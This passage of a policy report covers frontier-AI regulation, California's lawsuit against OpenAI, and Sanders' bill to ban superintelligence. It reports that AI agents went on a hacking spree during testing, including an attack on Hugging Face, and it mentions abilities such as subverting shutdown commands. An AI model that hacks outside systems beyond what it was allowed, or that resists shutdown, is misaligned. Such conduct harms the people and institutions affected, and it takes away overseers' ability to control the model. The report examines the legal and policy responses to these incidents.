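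New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the binding AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to write and follow a safety framework. A company that signs the code and then ignores its framework risks losing its simplest proof of compliance. In a letter about the state's plans, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers that had signed the European code as meeting California's requirements.

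The federal government had no equivalent rule. Executive Order 14409 set up a review of new models before release, but the review is voluntary, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Yet the Trump administration did keep finished models from customers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. Neither measure enforced a company's promise, and both concerned deployment, but they show that the administration could act quickly against a particular model.

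### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's caption cites two older and broader laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules, so the case does not appear to depend on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because "unlawful" can include breaches of other statutes, the state might still use a violation of SB 53 to support its case.

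Part of the suit resembles Sanders' charge of betrayal. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". His legal claim is that these assurances misled people. It is easier to prove that a statement about present practice, such as "we monitor our tests", was misleading than to prove the same of a promise about the future, because a company that sincerely promises to stop and later changes its mind has broken its promise but may not have lied in making it.

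The nuisance claim does not require a promise. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported Bonta's argument that OpenAI's practices could endanger the public, institutions and critical infrastructure. The state would have to show that the danger interferes with rights shared by the community, but not that any model had reached the Critical threshold, which is the subject of much of the dispute over Sanders' letter.

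Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem. The company publicly disclosed 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages, according to the complaint as quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the suit singled out his company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

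The state wants $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who was misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and asks for binding orders to end them.

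Those orders could matter more than the money. A judge could require better isolation or monitoring and punish OpenAI for disobeying, which no company framework allows an outsider to do. But the case concerns unsafe testing at OpenAI, so even a complete victory for the state would be unlikely to pause all AI development there, and it would not bind Anthropic or Meta.

### Sanders' September statement and bill

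On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In its statement, Sanders' office restated the three promises more loosely than the August letter had. In the new wording, for example, Meta's promise applied once its technology went beyond what the company could operate safely, unless safeguards were in place.

In the new wording, all three promises seem to depend on whether a company can control its technology. That makes the argument much easier to make, because the July incidents alone could meet that condition but not the conditions the companies had written. The August letter was the more reliable guide to the promises.

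Sanders' office also said in the statement that none of the companies had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words". By then, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing some work on Astra, and Anthropic had disclosed its own partial pause. Sanders could have argued that these steps were too small, but his office did not mention them.

His office said the bill would hold the companies "to their words". In fact it would go much further, as the announced terms show:

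| | Companies' promises | Sanders' bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | The company that made the promise | Every developer of advanced AI |
| What starts the pause | A dangerous model or missing safeguards | The law itself |
| Who decides when work resumes | The company | A new federal agency |
| Condition for resuming | Sufficient safeguards, in the company's judgment | The agency is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models |
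| Superintelligence | No ban | Permanent ban on developing or deploying it |
| Penalty | None in the promise | Up to 20 years in prison for people; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

The bill covers some points that Sanders left open in August. It specifies what would end the pause and removes the company's power to judge itself. It also addresses the problem of competition within the United States, since every American developer would have to stop at the same time. For the rest of the world, Sanders and Casar relied on international agreements and export controls, which would take time to work and might fail.

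The announcement leaves unclear how long the pause would last, because that depends on how quickly a government could create a cabinet-level agency and write its rules. It also leaves unclear what counts as superintelligence. The ban would cover systems that surpass human intelligence, but also systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Depending on the definition, this second category could include models far short of superintelligence, perhaps even some that already exist. Axios reported that the full text was not public when the bill was announced.

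On the same day, five state legislators who had sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws published a different proposal, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It called on the companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework immediately and let independent parties verify it. The legislators did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

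Their proposal fits the workers' petition better than Sanders' letter does, because no company would have to slow down without knowing what the others were doing. It could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when he signed the petition. A pause imposed by Congress would avoid it, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal among themselves.
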